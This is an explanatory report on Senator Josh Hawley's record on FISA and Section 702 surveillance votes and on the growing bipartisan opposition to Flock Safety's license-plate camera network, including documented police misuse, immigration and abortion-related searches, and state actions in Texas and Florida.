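Most of the measures in this campaign would restrict how companies treat their own users and customers. Flock's most important customers are police departments, so any rule that limits its network also limits the police. Hawley had not had to choose between restricting a company and preserving police powers in his earlier technology bills.

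## Hawley's record on government surveillance and policing

Before he wrote to Flock, Hawley had cast at least eleven recorded votes on federal surveillance, all concerning the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). This 1978 law set up a special court that meets in secret to approve spying on suspected foreign agents and terrorists. Hawley voted to renew FISA powers in 2020 but voted against renewing them in 2024 and 2026.

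### The Patriot Act powers, 2020

Common Dreams (2020) reported that three surveillance powers expired on 15 March 2020. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records. A "lone wolf" provision let the FBI wiretap suspected terrorists who belonged to no known group. A third provision let the FBI keep listening to a suspect who changed phone numbers, without a new warrant each time. The Senate took up a bill to renew all three until December 2023.

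On 13 May, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, proposed to stop the government from using Section 215 to collect Americans' web browsing and search history, so that agents would have needed a warrant to get it. Hawley voted for the proposal, which fell one vote short of the 60 required. The Congressional Record's *USA FREEDOM Reauthorization Act of 2020* (2020) gives the result as 59 to 37, with four senators absent.

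The next day Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, offered a much broader amendment that would have barred the use of FISA against Americans and sent such cases to ordinary federal courts. It failed 11 to 85, and Hawley voted no. He then voted for the bill, which passed 80 to 16, according to that day's Congressional Record.

Before the final vote, the Senate added a safeguard to the bill by adopting an amendment from Mike Lee of Utah, 77 to 19, according to the Congressional Record (2020). The amendment strengthened the role of outside advisers, who give the surveillance court a view other than the government's. Lee, a persistent critic of FISA, also voted for the final bill, but Durbin and Markey were among the 14 Democrats who voted no. So in 2020 Hawley wanted to protect one kind of private record and was otherwise willing to keep the system. The bill died after the House asked for a conference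 to settle the differences between the two chambers, according to LegiScan's *Votes*.

### Seven votes on Section 702

Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. If an American emails one of those foreigners, the agencies get that message too. The FBI can then search the collected messages for a particular American, again without a warrant.

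The dispute in Congress is mostly about searching for Americans in data collected by spying on foreigners. Few senators object to the spying itself, but many doubt that officials should be free to look up any American they choose just because the data was collected lawfully. A search of Flock's network raises a similar question, because the cameras have already photographed every passing car by the time an officer types in a plate.

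On 19 April 2024, hours before Section 702 was due to expire, the Senate voted on six amendments and then on renewal. The table shows how Hawley and two of his Democratic partners on AI bills voted, as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024).

| Measure | Result | Hawley | Durbin | Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop agencies from buying personal data to get around the need for a court order (Paul) | Failed, 31–61 | Yes | Yes | No |
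| Make the FBI director or attorney general part of the approval process for FBI searches (Marshall) | Failed, 17–75 | Yes | No | No |
| Remove a broader definition of the companies that must assist surveillance (Wyden) | Failed, 34–58 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bar the use of FISA against Americans (Paul) | Failed, 11–81 | Yes | No | No |
| Require a warrant or similar court order to read Americans' messages found in a search (Durbin) | Failed, 42–50 | Yes | Yes | No |
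| Expand the role of outside advisers and make the government disclose evidence that weakens its case (Lee) | Failed, 40–53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Renew Section 702 | Passed, 60–34 | No | No | Yes |

Only nine senators, all Republicans, voted for every amendment and against the bill. Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were the only senators who voted against Paul's ban on using FISA against Americans in 2020 but supported it in 2024. The 2024 version was stricter, since it forbade officials to search Section 702 data for Americans at all.

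Durbin's amendment was more moderate and came closer to passing. Agents could still have run a search on an American if it was likely to turn up foreign intelligence. They would have needed a court order to open the messages it returned, except in an emergency, with the person's consent or to defend against a cyberattack. Durbin said this would mean about 80 warrant requests a month. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, replied that the requirement would help Russia, China, Iran and Hamas, and that courts had repeatedly found no constitutional violation in the existing practice. Eighty requests a month doesn't sound like a crippling burden for federal agencies, though that figure doesn't measure the harm a delay could do in an urgent case outside the exceptions.

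Paul's amendment on buying data is the closest to the Flock dispute. Paul told the Senate that after *Carpenter* restricted warrantless access to phone location records, federal agencies bought location data from brokers instead. Police likewise pay Flock for access, though most courts have not required a warrant for plate records. Hawley voted for the amendment even though an opponent told senators that every law enforcement agency in America opposed it.

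But Paul did not present it as a limit on local police. His examples were federal agencies, such as the Secret Service and the tax authorities, and he praised local officers and sheriffs as the people who respect the Fourth Amendment most. A Republican could therefore support him with only federal agencies in mind.

Hawley supported Roger Marshall's amendment, which fits less well with a concern for privacy. The bill kept political appointees out of the approval of FBI searches, and Marshall, a Kansas Republican, wanted to restore the role of the bureau's leaders. He argued that career officials, many of them FBI agents, had worked against Donald Trump during his first term. Marco Rubio, then a Florida senator, answered that political appointees were more likely to use searches for political ends. No Democrat voted for the amendment. Hawley's support suggests that he distrusted the FBI's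 career staff as well as the power they held.

Hawley's partners on technology did not always vote with him on surveillance. Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 AI framework with him, took the opposite side on all seven votes in the table. So did Warner, who had supported Hawley's Do Not Track Act and who led the case for renewal as chairman of the Intelligence Committee. Durbin voted with Hawley on five of the seven.

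### A vote against his own party's government

In April 2026, the Senate extended Section 702 until 30 April by a voice vote that recorded no senator's position (Cappelletti and Mascaro, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026). It then extended the program by another 45 days, also by voice vote (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Approves 45-Day Extension of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

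On 5 June, Hawley voted against a motion by Republican leaders to begin debate on a three-year FISA renewal. The motion failed by 47 votes to 52. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) lists him among seven Republicans who voted no, including his Missouri colleague Eric Schmitt. If all seven had voted yes, the motion would have had a majority of 54 to 45.

The Democrats and Republicans in that majority had different reasons. Democrats were protesting President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Warner, who had been expected to support the renewal, said Pulte had already used confidential information as a weapon. The Washington Examiner's *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up* (2026) distinguished this protest from the Republicans'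 case. CBS News reported that a key Republican objection was that the law could be used to spy on Americans without a warrant. Hawley's vote fits that objection and his 2024 votes, but it did not create an alliance with the Democrats who voted the same way.

Hawley's 2026 vote on Section 702 is still the best evidence against a purely partisan explanation of his record. His opposition in 2024 could have been partisan, since Joe Biden's officials were using Section 702 then, but he opposed it again in 2026, when Trump's officials were using it.

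Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued because the law lets the agencies rely on the surveillance court's yearly approval until it expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme. As of mid-November, negotiators had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil-liberties and other groups opposed that route and asked for a warrant requirement.

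Supporters of the programme can cite the fall in FBI searches for Americans from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose to 7,413 in 2025. The overall decline suggests that internal rules can prevent many unnecessary searches. But the FBI still decides which searches are necessary, and the warrant amendments were meant to change that.

### The senators' phone records

Between the votes of 2024 and 2026, Hawley learned that federal investigators had examined his phone records. On 6 October 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, released a September 2023 FBI document from the investigation led by Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump over the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The document named eight Republican senators, including Hawley, and one Republican House member.

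The records covered 4 to 7 January 2021, the days around the Capitol riot. They showed which numbers each phone had called or received calls from, the time and length of each call, and some general location information. They did not include what anyone had said. Hawley nevertheless told Attorney General Pam Bondi at a hearing the next day that the FBI had "tapped" his phone. That was wrong, since tapping a phone means listening to its calls. Smith's lawyers said obtaining the records had been lawful and proper.

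Hawley exaggerated, but his underlying grievance was reasonable. A list of calls can reveal whom a senator consulted during a constitutional crisis, much as a list of plate sightings can reveal whom a driver visits. Still, investigators had an obvious reason to look at those four days, because Trump and his allies had been calling members of Congress to try to delay the certification of the election.

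The disclosure can't explain Hawley's votes of April 2024, which came a year and a half earlier. It may have hardened his views by June 2026, but it had no direct connection with Section 702. Investigators had subpoenaed the records from phone companies, so none of the changes Hawley supported to how Section 702 data is searched would have protected him.

### Police and immigration enforcement

Hawley has nonetheless supported the police. In August 2021, when many Republicans were attacking calls to "defund the police", he proposed a budget amendment in favour of hiring 100,000 more officers. The Senate adopted it by a wide margin, although such amendments do not themselves provide money.

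His record on immigration is similar. In January 2025 he and every other Republican senator voted for the Laken Riley Act, which passed 64 to 35. It requires federal agents to detain immigrants who are in the country illegally and have been charged with theft or certain other crimes. In July he voted for the budget law that gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement roughly $75 billion, much of it for detention.

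These votes are consistent with his votes on FISA, because a senator can want more officers and also want them to get a judge's approval before they search private records. The two aims conflict only when a search tool saves police time, as Flock's does. If officers need a warrant for each query, they will make fewer queries, and some of the ones they don't make would have helped solve crimes.

### A settled distrust, or a new target?

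The Flock inquiry may reflect a distrust of surveillance that Hawley already had, or it may extend his fight with technology companies to one that happens to sell to the police.

Hawley's voting record suggests, to some extent, that he is concerned about government surveillance as well as corporate power. By August 2026 he had twice opposed the renewal of Section 702, under presidents of both parties, and had voted to require warrants for browsing records, for Americans' messages and, in effect, for data that agencies buy. Concern about corporate power alone would not explain these votes, several of which were for limits on the government that did not penalise any company.

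Hawley's position on surveillance was not fully settled, since it had hardened only after 2020, when he voted to renew the Patriot Act powers. These measures were also all aimed mainly at federal agencies, above all the FBI, which many Republicans believed had mistreated Trump. Hawley had consistently supported local police, so while his votes make his interest in warrants unsurprising, they gave no reason to expect that he would apply it to a town's police department. His campaign against technology companies helps explain that step, because he could direct his criticism at a company and question a police tool without attacking the police.

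A senator may vote for a warrant requirement out of principle, out of anger at the FBI, or because voters at home want it, and a roll call does not show which. Hawley did not speak in the short Senate debate of April 2024, so the record of that night shows how he voted on seven questions but does not include his reasons.

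## Flock's early critics: civil-liberties groups and Democrats, 2025 to mid-2026

When Hawley wrote to Flock in August 2026, the ACLU had already been warning about the company for more than four years, the Institute for Justice was appealing its case against Norfolk's cameras, and Democrats in Congress had been questioning Flock for a year. Most of the early attention came from two disclosures in May 2025, one about immigration and the other about abortion. They made Flock a national story, but they also made opposition to it look like a Democratic cause.

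### What the three groups objected to

The ACLU published a report on plate readers in 2013, four years before Flock existed. In *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (2022), its analyst Jay Stanley objected that Flock joined the cameras of homeowners' associations and police departments into a central network, which he thought more dangerous than scattered private cameras. He accepted that a plate reader would pose little risk if it only checked plates against a sound list of wanted cars.

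Stanley also pointed out that no law made Flock keep its promise to delete records after 30 days, so a future management short of money might sell them instead. He quoted Langley's reply when Vice News asked whether the network could help to deport people: if a state allowed it, "we would not be in a position to stop them".

The ACLU has opposed Flock mostly at the city level. Its state affiliates lobby councils to cancel contracts, and in California they sent letters demanding that more than 70 police agencies stop sharing plate data with states that had criminalised abortion, according to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*. In February 2026 the ACLU published a model bill to regulate the cameras strictly, but by September it was telling senators that a ban would be better.

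The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has worked largely by obtaining police records and going to court, often with the ACLU. In 2021 the two groups sued the sheriff of Marin County, California, for sharing drivers' data with federal immigration agencies, and the next year he agreed to stop sharing it outside the state. In November 2025 they sued San Jose over warrantless searches. EFF would welcome data being kept for minutes instead of weeks, but it considers ending the programmes the strongest protection.

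The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm behind the Norfolk case, makes a narrower argument. "The government cannot monitor someone's daily movements without a warrant based on probable cause," its lawyer Michael Soyfer said in the firm's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026). The firm sued Norfolk on 21 October 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, seven months before the disclosures about immigration and abortion. Its evidence was the number of times the city's cameras had photographed the two plaintiffs' cars, which was 475 and 325 in four and a half months, according to WHRO (2026), a Virginia public broadcaster.

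The groups help each other in court but want different things. The Institute objects to police tracking people without a judge's approval. EFF and, by late 2026, the ACLU would rather the cameras did not photograph everyone in the first place. The Institute's argument also applies regardless of who the driver is or what the police want, so conservatives could accept it much more easily than the argument Democrats were about to make.

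### Searches for immigration agents

Flock permanently records every search in the log of each agency whose cameras were searched. The company presents this as a safeguard, and it became one, though not in the way Flock had planned. Because officers across the country were running network searches, a single small department's log contained queries from all over the United States.

In spring 2025, anonymous researchers used a public records request to get a log of Flock searches from the police in Danville, Illinois. The log contained more than 4,000 searches connected with federal agencies or possibly with immigration, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Officers had typed "immigration", "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) or "ICE+ERO" (ICE's deportation branch) as their reason. ICE had no formal contract with Flock, so it was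 asking local police to look up cars. Searches that mentioned ICE went back to the Biden administration, but all those that gave "immigration" as the reason came after Donald Trump's inauguration.

The figure of 4,000 includes informal favours and searches that only might have concerned immigration. Some branches of ICE also investigate trafficking and other crimes, so the figure is not a count of attempted deportations. Still, Illinois law forbids using plate data for immigration enforcement, and officers in other states had been searching Illinois cameras for that purpose.

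Flock first responded by tightening its rules for Illinois. Flock Safety (2025) announced on 12 June that it had cut 47 agencies off from the state's data and begun excluding Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained a forbidden term. It also stopped police elsewhere from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia through its nationwide lookup tool, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*.

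A week later Langley defended the principle, writing in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that whether to work with federal agents was "a local decision". He gave examples that few people would object to, such as a child sex trafficking case near Detroit and a $12 million jewel robbery in Denver. But local police can make that decision only if they know what they are agreeing to, and police in Mount Prospect, Illinois, said they had joined the nationwide tool without realising that it would open their data to agencies with which they had no agreement.

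Flock had also assured customers that it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access. In August a Denver television station, 9 News, revealed that the department's Customs and Border Protection agency (CBP) could search the network directly. Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, admitted that Flock had run trials with CBP and with Homeland Security Investigations, a division of ICE, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. He said some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had "communicated poorly". Flock paused the trials, gave federal users a separate label and promised to keep them out of statewide and nationwide searches.

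The agencies had run about 375 searches in total, far fewer than local police had run for immigration. The false assurance did more damage than the searches, because cities had relied on it when they decided what to share. Removing federal users also did not stop local officers from searching on their behalf. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported that the state's wildlife police were still running searches for ICE in January 2026, each across more than 5,000 networks.

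### The Texas search

On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in the Johnson County, Texas, sheriff's office looked up a woman's car on Flock and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Later that month, 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* revealed that his search covered cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

Sheriff Adam King said it was a welfare check. He said the woman had given herself an abortion, her family feared she would bleed to death, and deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock adopted this account, saying she was a missing person and "never under criminal investigation". Langley called the coverage clickbait.

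In October EFF published the incident report and a sworn statement by the lead detective, which contradict the sheriff on several points:

- Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus", and it stayed open for more than a month.
- The caller was the woman's partner. He reported the abortion more than two weeks after it happened, so an emergency from blood loss was unlikely by then.
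- Deputies collected his photographs, the envelope in which the pills had arrived and the instructions for taking them. They asked the district attorney's office about charging her and learned that Texas law did not allow it.
- The sergeant searched twice, under the number of the death investigation. The first search covered 17,684 cameras and the previous week, and the second covered 83,345 cameras and a month.

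A week after the searches, the woman came to the sheriff's office. Deputies interviewed her about the abortion and read her text messages before they understood that she wanted to report her partner for choking her and holding a gun to her head. He now faces charges over the alleged assault.

Some evidence does point to concern for her safety. The sergeant wrote that the call made no sense to him, that he suspected the partner of having hurt her, and that he wanted to check that she and her children were all right. But he wrote this on 5 June, about a week after the story broke, and he didn't explain the reason he had typed. Neither his report nor the detective's mentions a worried family, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. The sergeant may well have been worried about her while his colleagues were investigating her, but the sheriff's claim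 that nobody was investigating her cannot be right.

Flock did not retract its account. A spokesman told 404 Media that the case report showed the authorities explicitly saying they could not charge the woman. This is true, but the authorities knew it because they had asked whether they could charge her.

The search would be a problem even if the sheriff had been right about everything, because nobody in the other states had to approve it.

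### A House inquiry without a subpoena

On 6 August 2025 two Democrats opened an inquiry into Flock. Robert Garcia of California was the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was the senior Democrat on its health care subcommittee. Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025) asked Langley for documents within two weeks and a briefing by 8 September. Their main demands were:

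- every nationwide search whose stated reason mentioned abortion, ICE or CBP, with its date, its place and the agency behind it;
- any contracts between Flock and ICE;
- Flock's rules on who could see the data, and whether it ever required a warrant;
- the number of times Flock had blocked a search because of the reason given;
- all its communications since 1 June with police agencies in the nationwide tool.

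The second-to-last demand was the shrewdest, because it tested whether Flock's rules had any effect. But Republicans controlled the House, so the two Democrats could not issue a subpoena on their own. They sent copies to the committee's Republican chairmen, neither of whom had signed. Ban the Cams (2025), an activist site, reported that Flock was prepared to cooperate.

The two Democrats built their case on abortion and deportation, but the details of their letter were less partisan. They accepted that plate readers help to find stolen cars and abducted children, and they quoted privacy guidance that the Justice Department had issued in Trump's first term. Their footnotes cited the Cato Institute and an Institute for Justice campaign against a camera outside a family's home in Arkansas. They had evidently noticed that libertarians shared some of their concerns.

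### Wyden changes his mind

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon began by negotiating with Flock. In July 2025 the company agreed to give Oregon the same filter as Illinois, to block searches from other states if the stated reason concerned immigration or abortion. Police welcomed the deal, but opponents of the cameras said officers could easily bypass the filter, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock Safety to filter out immigration, abortion-related searches of Oregon license plates* (2025).

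Within three months Wyden agreed with the opponents. Wyden (2025) told Langley on 16 October that abuse of the cameras was "not only likely but inevitable", and he advised local officials to remove them.

He argued that the filter could stop only officers who admitted what they were doing, and that a city could not check the reasons that officers elsewhere entered. Flock's software looked for forbidden words in the reason an officer typed, but the officer could type anything, including "investigation" or "crime". EFF had given Wyden's staff data on 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month period. In more than 14 per cent of them, about 1.6 million, the whole reason was the word "investigation", without a case number. Until 18 August, an optional setting let officers enter a case number and no reason. Flock removed it shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

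Flock had also given police a strong incentive to share, because an agency could search cameras nationwide only if it opened its own to the other agencies taking part. Of Flock's police customers, 75 per cent had joined. The company did not check their searches on its own initiative, and its communications chief had told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police".

Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that Wyden had posed "a series of hypotheticals" and had no support for calling future abuse inevitable, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Flock cannot live up to its commitment, Wyden says* (2025). Haley was right that "inevitable" is a prediction, and a vague entry is not proof of misuse, since most officers who type "investigation" are probably investigating an ordinary crime. But he didn't address the filter's weakness. If honest and dishonest searches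 look the same in the log, neither Flock nor Wyden can show how well the safeguards work.

Wyden was mostly following his constituents. Eugene's city council had voted unanimously to pause its cameras eight days before he sent the letter.

### Stolen passwords

On 3 November Wyden and Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Flock for not requiring multi-factor authentication, in which users need both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Without it, anyone who steals or borrows one officer's password can search most of the network.

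Wyden (2025) and Krishnamoorthi reported that a database of logins stolen by malicious software contained passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts, and that a security researcher had seen what appeared to be Flock accounts for sale on a Russian-language crime forum. They also described a case in Palos Heights, Illinois, where a federal drug agent used a local detective's password, without the detective's knowledge, to look for someone suspected of an "immigration violation", according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. They argued that the FTC had already treated the same security failure as an unfair business practice in cases against Uber and three other companies.

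Haley answered that multi-factor authentication was on by default and that 97 per cent of police users had it, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity protections*. Flock had made it the default in November 2024. The company's *Security Claims & Facts* also said that nobody had ever hacked its cloud platform and that there was "zero evidence" of foreign access.

These answers made the problem look smaller but did not remove it, because a thief with a valid password could still log in to a single unprotected account without hacking anything. But the two Democrats did not show that anybody had used the 35 stolen passwords to search for a car. Smalley noted in *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices* that the FTC did not respond to a request for comment.

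Flock gave way nine months later. It made multi-factor authentication compulsory at the beginning of August 2026. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, then announced further changes on 13 August, several of which answered the critics of 2025:

- **Retention.** Flock cut its default period from 30 days to seven. Existing customers would keep the period they already had.
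- **Reasons.** A city would be able to choose the offences for which other agencies could search its cameras. By the end of the year every police search would need a case code, except in emergencies, which an administrator would review.
- **Auditing.** Software that flags unusual searches, which just over a third of customers had adopted, would become compulsory for police by the end of the year.

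The auditing rule was a real change for a company that had said policing the police was not its job. The other changes are weaker than they sound. The ACLU of South Dakota's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objected that Flock had tried filtering by purpose before and that officers had easily got round it. A case code is harder to invent than the word "investigation", but requiring one would not have stopped the Texas search, which had a genuine case number.

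### Why few Republicans joined

No Republican signed the House letter, Wyden's letter or the request to the FTC, although Republicans had worked with Wyden on privacy before. A Republican co-sponsored his 2020 amendment on browsing records, and Hawley voted for it.

Republicans probably stayed out largely because of the examples the critics chose. Krishnamoorthi's office said the inquiry was about the safety and civil liberties of "women, immigrants, and other vulnerable Americans", according to 404 Media. A Republican who joined it would have been objecting to police helping enforce immigration law, in the same year that the party had toughened that law and given ICE far more money. Many conservatives saw nothing wrong with such searches. In August 2026 the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) still described them as a roundabout but legal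 way to find people. Republicans who supported abortion bans had a similar reason to stay out of the Texas case, and the sheriff's story of a worried family made the case easy to dismiss.

The early remedies had the same limitation, because a filter for immigration and abortion terms did not help drivers who were worried about neither issue. The cities that dropped Flock in 2025 included Austin, Evanston, Eugene and Cambridge, all strongly Democratic.

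The request to the FTC fits this explanation less well. It was mostly about hackers, foreign spies and wasted taxpayers' money, which ought to have appealed to Republicans, and it listed visits to places of worship among the trips that Flock's data could expose. Flock may already have seemed like a Democratic issue by then, or Wyden and Krishnamoorthi may not have looked for a Republican to sign the request.

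Outside Congress, some on the right had objected from the start. The Institute for Justice was already in court, and in the 2025 article *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*, the libertarian magazine Reason criticised the immigration searches. But libertarians have often opposed immigration enforcement too, so their objections did not show populist Republicans why their own voters should care.

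Senator Josh Hawley's letter of August 2026 described the people at risk differently. His office quoted him as saying that Flock's internal policies were the only safeguards for "hundreds of millions of Americans". The ACLU was also broadening its appeal. A 2026 toolkit from the ACLU of Indiana still mentioned ICE and the Texas woman, but added that a federal agency had used plate readers to identify people at a gun show.

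## How Republicans turned against Flock in 2026

The Republican turn against Flock took a little over four months. In April 2026 two House Republicans introduced a bill that covered plate readers along with other surveillance tools. By early September at least eleven had backed bills restricting the cameras, and the governors of Texas and Florida had acted as well. Most of this happened in the seven weeks after mid-July. Hawley wrote to Flock on 26 August, four months after the first House Republicans acted and one day before the governor of Texas did.

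### The House Republicans who moved first

Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Lauren Boebert of Colorado introduced the Surveillance Accountability Act on 23 April. It would require government agencies, including local ones, to get a warrant before surveilling Americans. Their announcement, *Representatives Massie, Boebert Introduce Surveillance Accountability Act* (Office of Rep. Lauren Boebert, 2026), lists plate readers after facial recognition among the technologies they had in mind. As an example, Boebert told reporters that investigators had used facial recognition to check whether relatives she had brought to the Capitol were in the crowds on 6 January 2021 (Newsweek, 2026).

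In May, Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Jesús García, an Illinois Democrat, tried to add a limit on plate readers to a $580 billion highway bill. The privacy group EPIC and its allies urged Congress to support the amendment, pointing out that the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on a nationwide plate-reader system. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both voted against it, and it failed. *Legislation Killed Would Have Effectively Blocked Police LPR, Including Flock* (2026) noted that García did not speak for his own proposal during a 14-hour hearing, and that one of Flock's lobbyists had once been his chief of staff. That looks bad, but it doesn't show that lobbying defeated the amendment, which the committee's leaders from both parties opposed anyway.

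In July, Republicans introduced two bills that dealt more directly with the cameras. On July 15, Keith Self of Texas, joined by Eli Crane of Arizona and Andrew Clyde of Georgia, introduced a bill to require federal agents to get a warrant before searching plate data held by states and towns. Six days later, Tim Burchett of Tennessee introduced one that named Flock and would ban federal agencies from using such cameras. "We gotta ban these dadgum things," Burchett said, according to *Your car is being tracked without a warrant*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that praised the effort.

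His bill would not have banned the cameras, since a town could still have bought them with its own money. The Washington Times (2026) reviewed the proposals on 20 August and found none in Congress that would outlaw plate readers. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had promised such a bill in July but had not introduced it.

In early August a police officer followed Marlin Stutzman of Indiana home after Flock flagged his car, whose registration had expired. Stutzman called the technology "invasive" and said he was working on a bill. Greg Steube of Florida called for a warrant requirement. At the start of September Massie and Eric Burlison of Missouri introduced the Flock-Off Act, which would end most federal funding for plate readers. Four more Republicans and one Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, co-sponsored it, according to Reason.

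These Republicans were not following Donald Trump. On 17 August, in his first comment on the cameras, the president said they had "pros and cons" and that his administration was studying them. By mid-September he had come out in favour of the cameras, and a TechRadar headline quoted him as saying "I like them".

### Officers who tracked people they knew

Flock became notorious in 2025 for misuse involving immigrants and a woman who had had an abortion. In the summer of 2026, the press reported many cases of police officers using plate readers to track people they were dating, had dated or disliked.

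On 27 April the Institute for Justice reported at least 18 occasions in recent years on which police had reportedly used plate readers to stalk romantic interests. By 20 August its count had passed 40, according to the Washington Times. The count covers all plate readers, not only Flock's, and consists of allegations, some of which no court has tested. Misuse probably did not rise as fast as the count, because journalists and drivers were looking for it much harder by August.

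Several of the known cases went on for a long time:

- A Milwaukee officer searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner nearly 180 times in two months. The two found out by looking up their own plates on a public website that publishes search logs, and he resigned.
- The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked his former girlfriend 164 times, in a case that Reason cited.
- An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 counts of misusing public information for allegedly watching 11 people for more than a year. The Texas Tribune found that at least six Texas police and sheriff's departments had announced suspensions, investigations or charges within a single month.
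- Police in Wisconsin searched for a Navy veteran more than 100 times after he had lawfully filmed a traffic stop, Reason reported.

In mid-September, TechRadar reported the arrest of three police officers over alleged misuse. This kept the subject in the news but came too late to explain why Republicans had turned against Flock.

The number of abuses is unknown, because they come to light only when someone reads the search logs. The Milwaukee case surfaced only because the victims checked. But police ran about 615,000 searches in June 2026 on the Texas state police's cameras alone, so 40 cases in several years could be a tiny share of the total. The cases do show that a single officer can search for the same person a hundred times or more before anyone steps in.

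Republicans could take up these cases much more easily than those of 2025. The victims were former girlfriends and a veteran, and a conservative could defend them without criticising immigration enforcement or an abortion ban. Defending them also didn't require attacking the police in general, because the culprit was an individual officer, and his own department often disowned him.

Mistakes by the system had a similar effect. In early August, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, held a woman at gunpoint on a motorway because an alert from a Flock camera had linked her car to a murder investigation. Milwaukee police later said the alert should have been deleted days before the stop.

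### What the governors' orders stopped

On the night of 27 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas state agencies to stop paying for Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune was about to report that a small state agency, with a board mostly appointed by Abbott, had spent at least $30 million since 2023 helping police install at least 3,200 of them. The money came from a $1 charge on car insurance policies. The legislature had approved the charge to fight catalytic converter theft, and lawmakers told the Tribune that nobody had discussed using the money for such cameras. Earlier that week Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, had released an advertisement blaming him for the spread of the cameras.

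Abbott explained himself the next morning on the conservative commentator Glenn Beck's radio programme. He cited the Lufkin officer and said the cameras would have to be "used responsibly if they're used at all".

Abbott's order stopped new state funding but changed little else. The state police paused installing more cameras but kept using the ones they had, which numbered at least 940 by early September. The Texas Tribune analysed the June records and found that other agencies were searching this network once every four seconds on average, with 48 per cent of the searches coming from outside Texas. Abbott let cities decide whether to switch off cameras the state had already paid for. Dallas said it would shut down 321 and El Paso 150. Together, these make up less than 4 per cent of the Flock cameras in Texas, which the campaign site DeFlock estimates at 13,000 or more.

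The Tribune may have done more than the governor to restrict searches, by questioning the state police. The state police had said that only agencies with signed agreements could use their data, and 206 Texas departments had one. The Tribune asked why more than 2,800 others had searched the data in June. The state police replied that agencies without an agreement had been able to look up full plate numbers, but could no longer search at all.

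Florida went further on 31 August, when its transport department revoked every permit for plate readers beside state highways, whichever company made them, and gave police 30 days to remove them. Governor Ron DeSantis needed no vote because state law, as published by the Florida Senate, already required police to remove a reader within 30 days if the department told them to. Florida was the first state to remove existing Flock cameras from its highways, according to NOTUS's *Florida Becomes First State to Remove Flock Cameras From State Roads*.

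But the order did not apply to private land or to city and county roads, which have most of Florida's plate readers, as the Washington Examiner's *Florida agencies blocked from putting Flock cameras on state highways* pointed out. Tampa had to remove only 17, and its acting police chief still called the readers an important tool (City of Tampa, 2026).

Some local officials went further than the order required. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, stopped using plate readers throughout his county the same day and said it was his job to listen to citizens' concerns (Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers*, 2026). The sheriff of Putnam County also ended his Flock programme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) described a surge of Florida governments cancelling or pausing contracts, but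 warned that Texas police could still buy cameras with city, county, federal or private money.

### Government power or corporate power

Libertarian Republicans object mainly to what government does and spends. Right populists also count large companies among the elites that threaten ordinary people. Most of the House Republicans who criticized Flock gave libertarian reasons.

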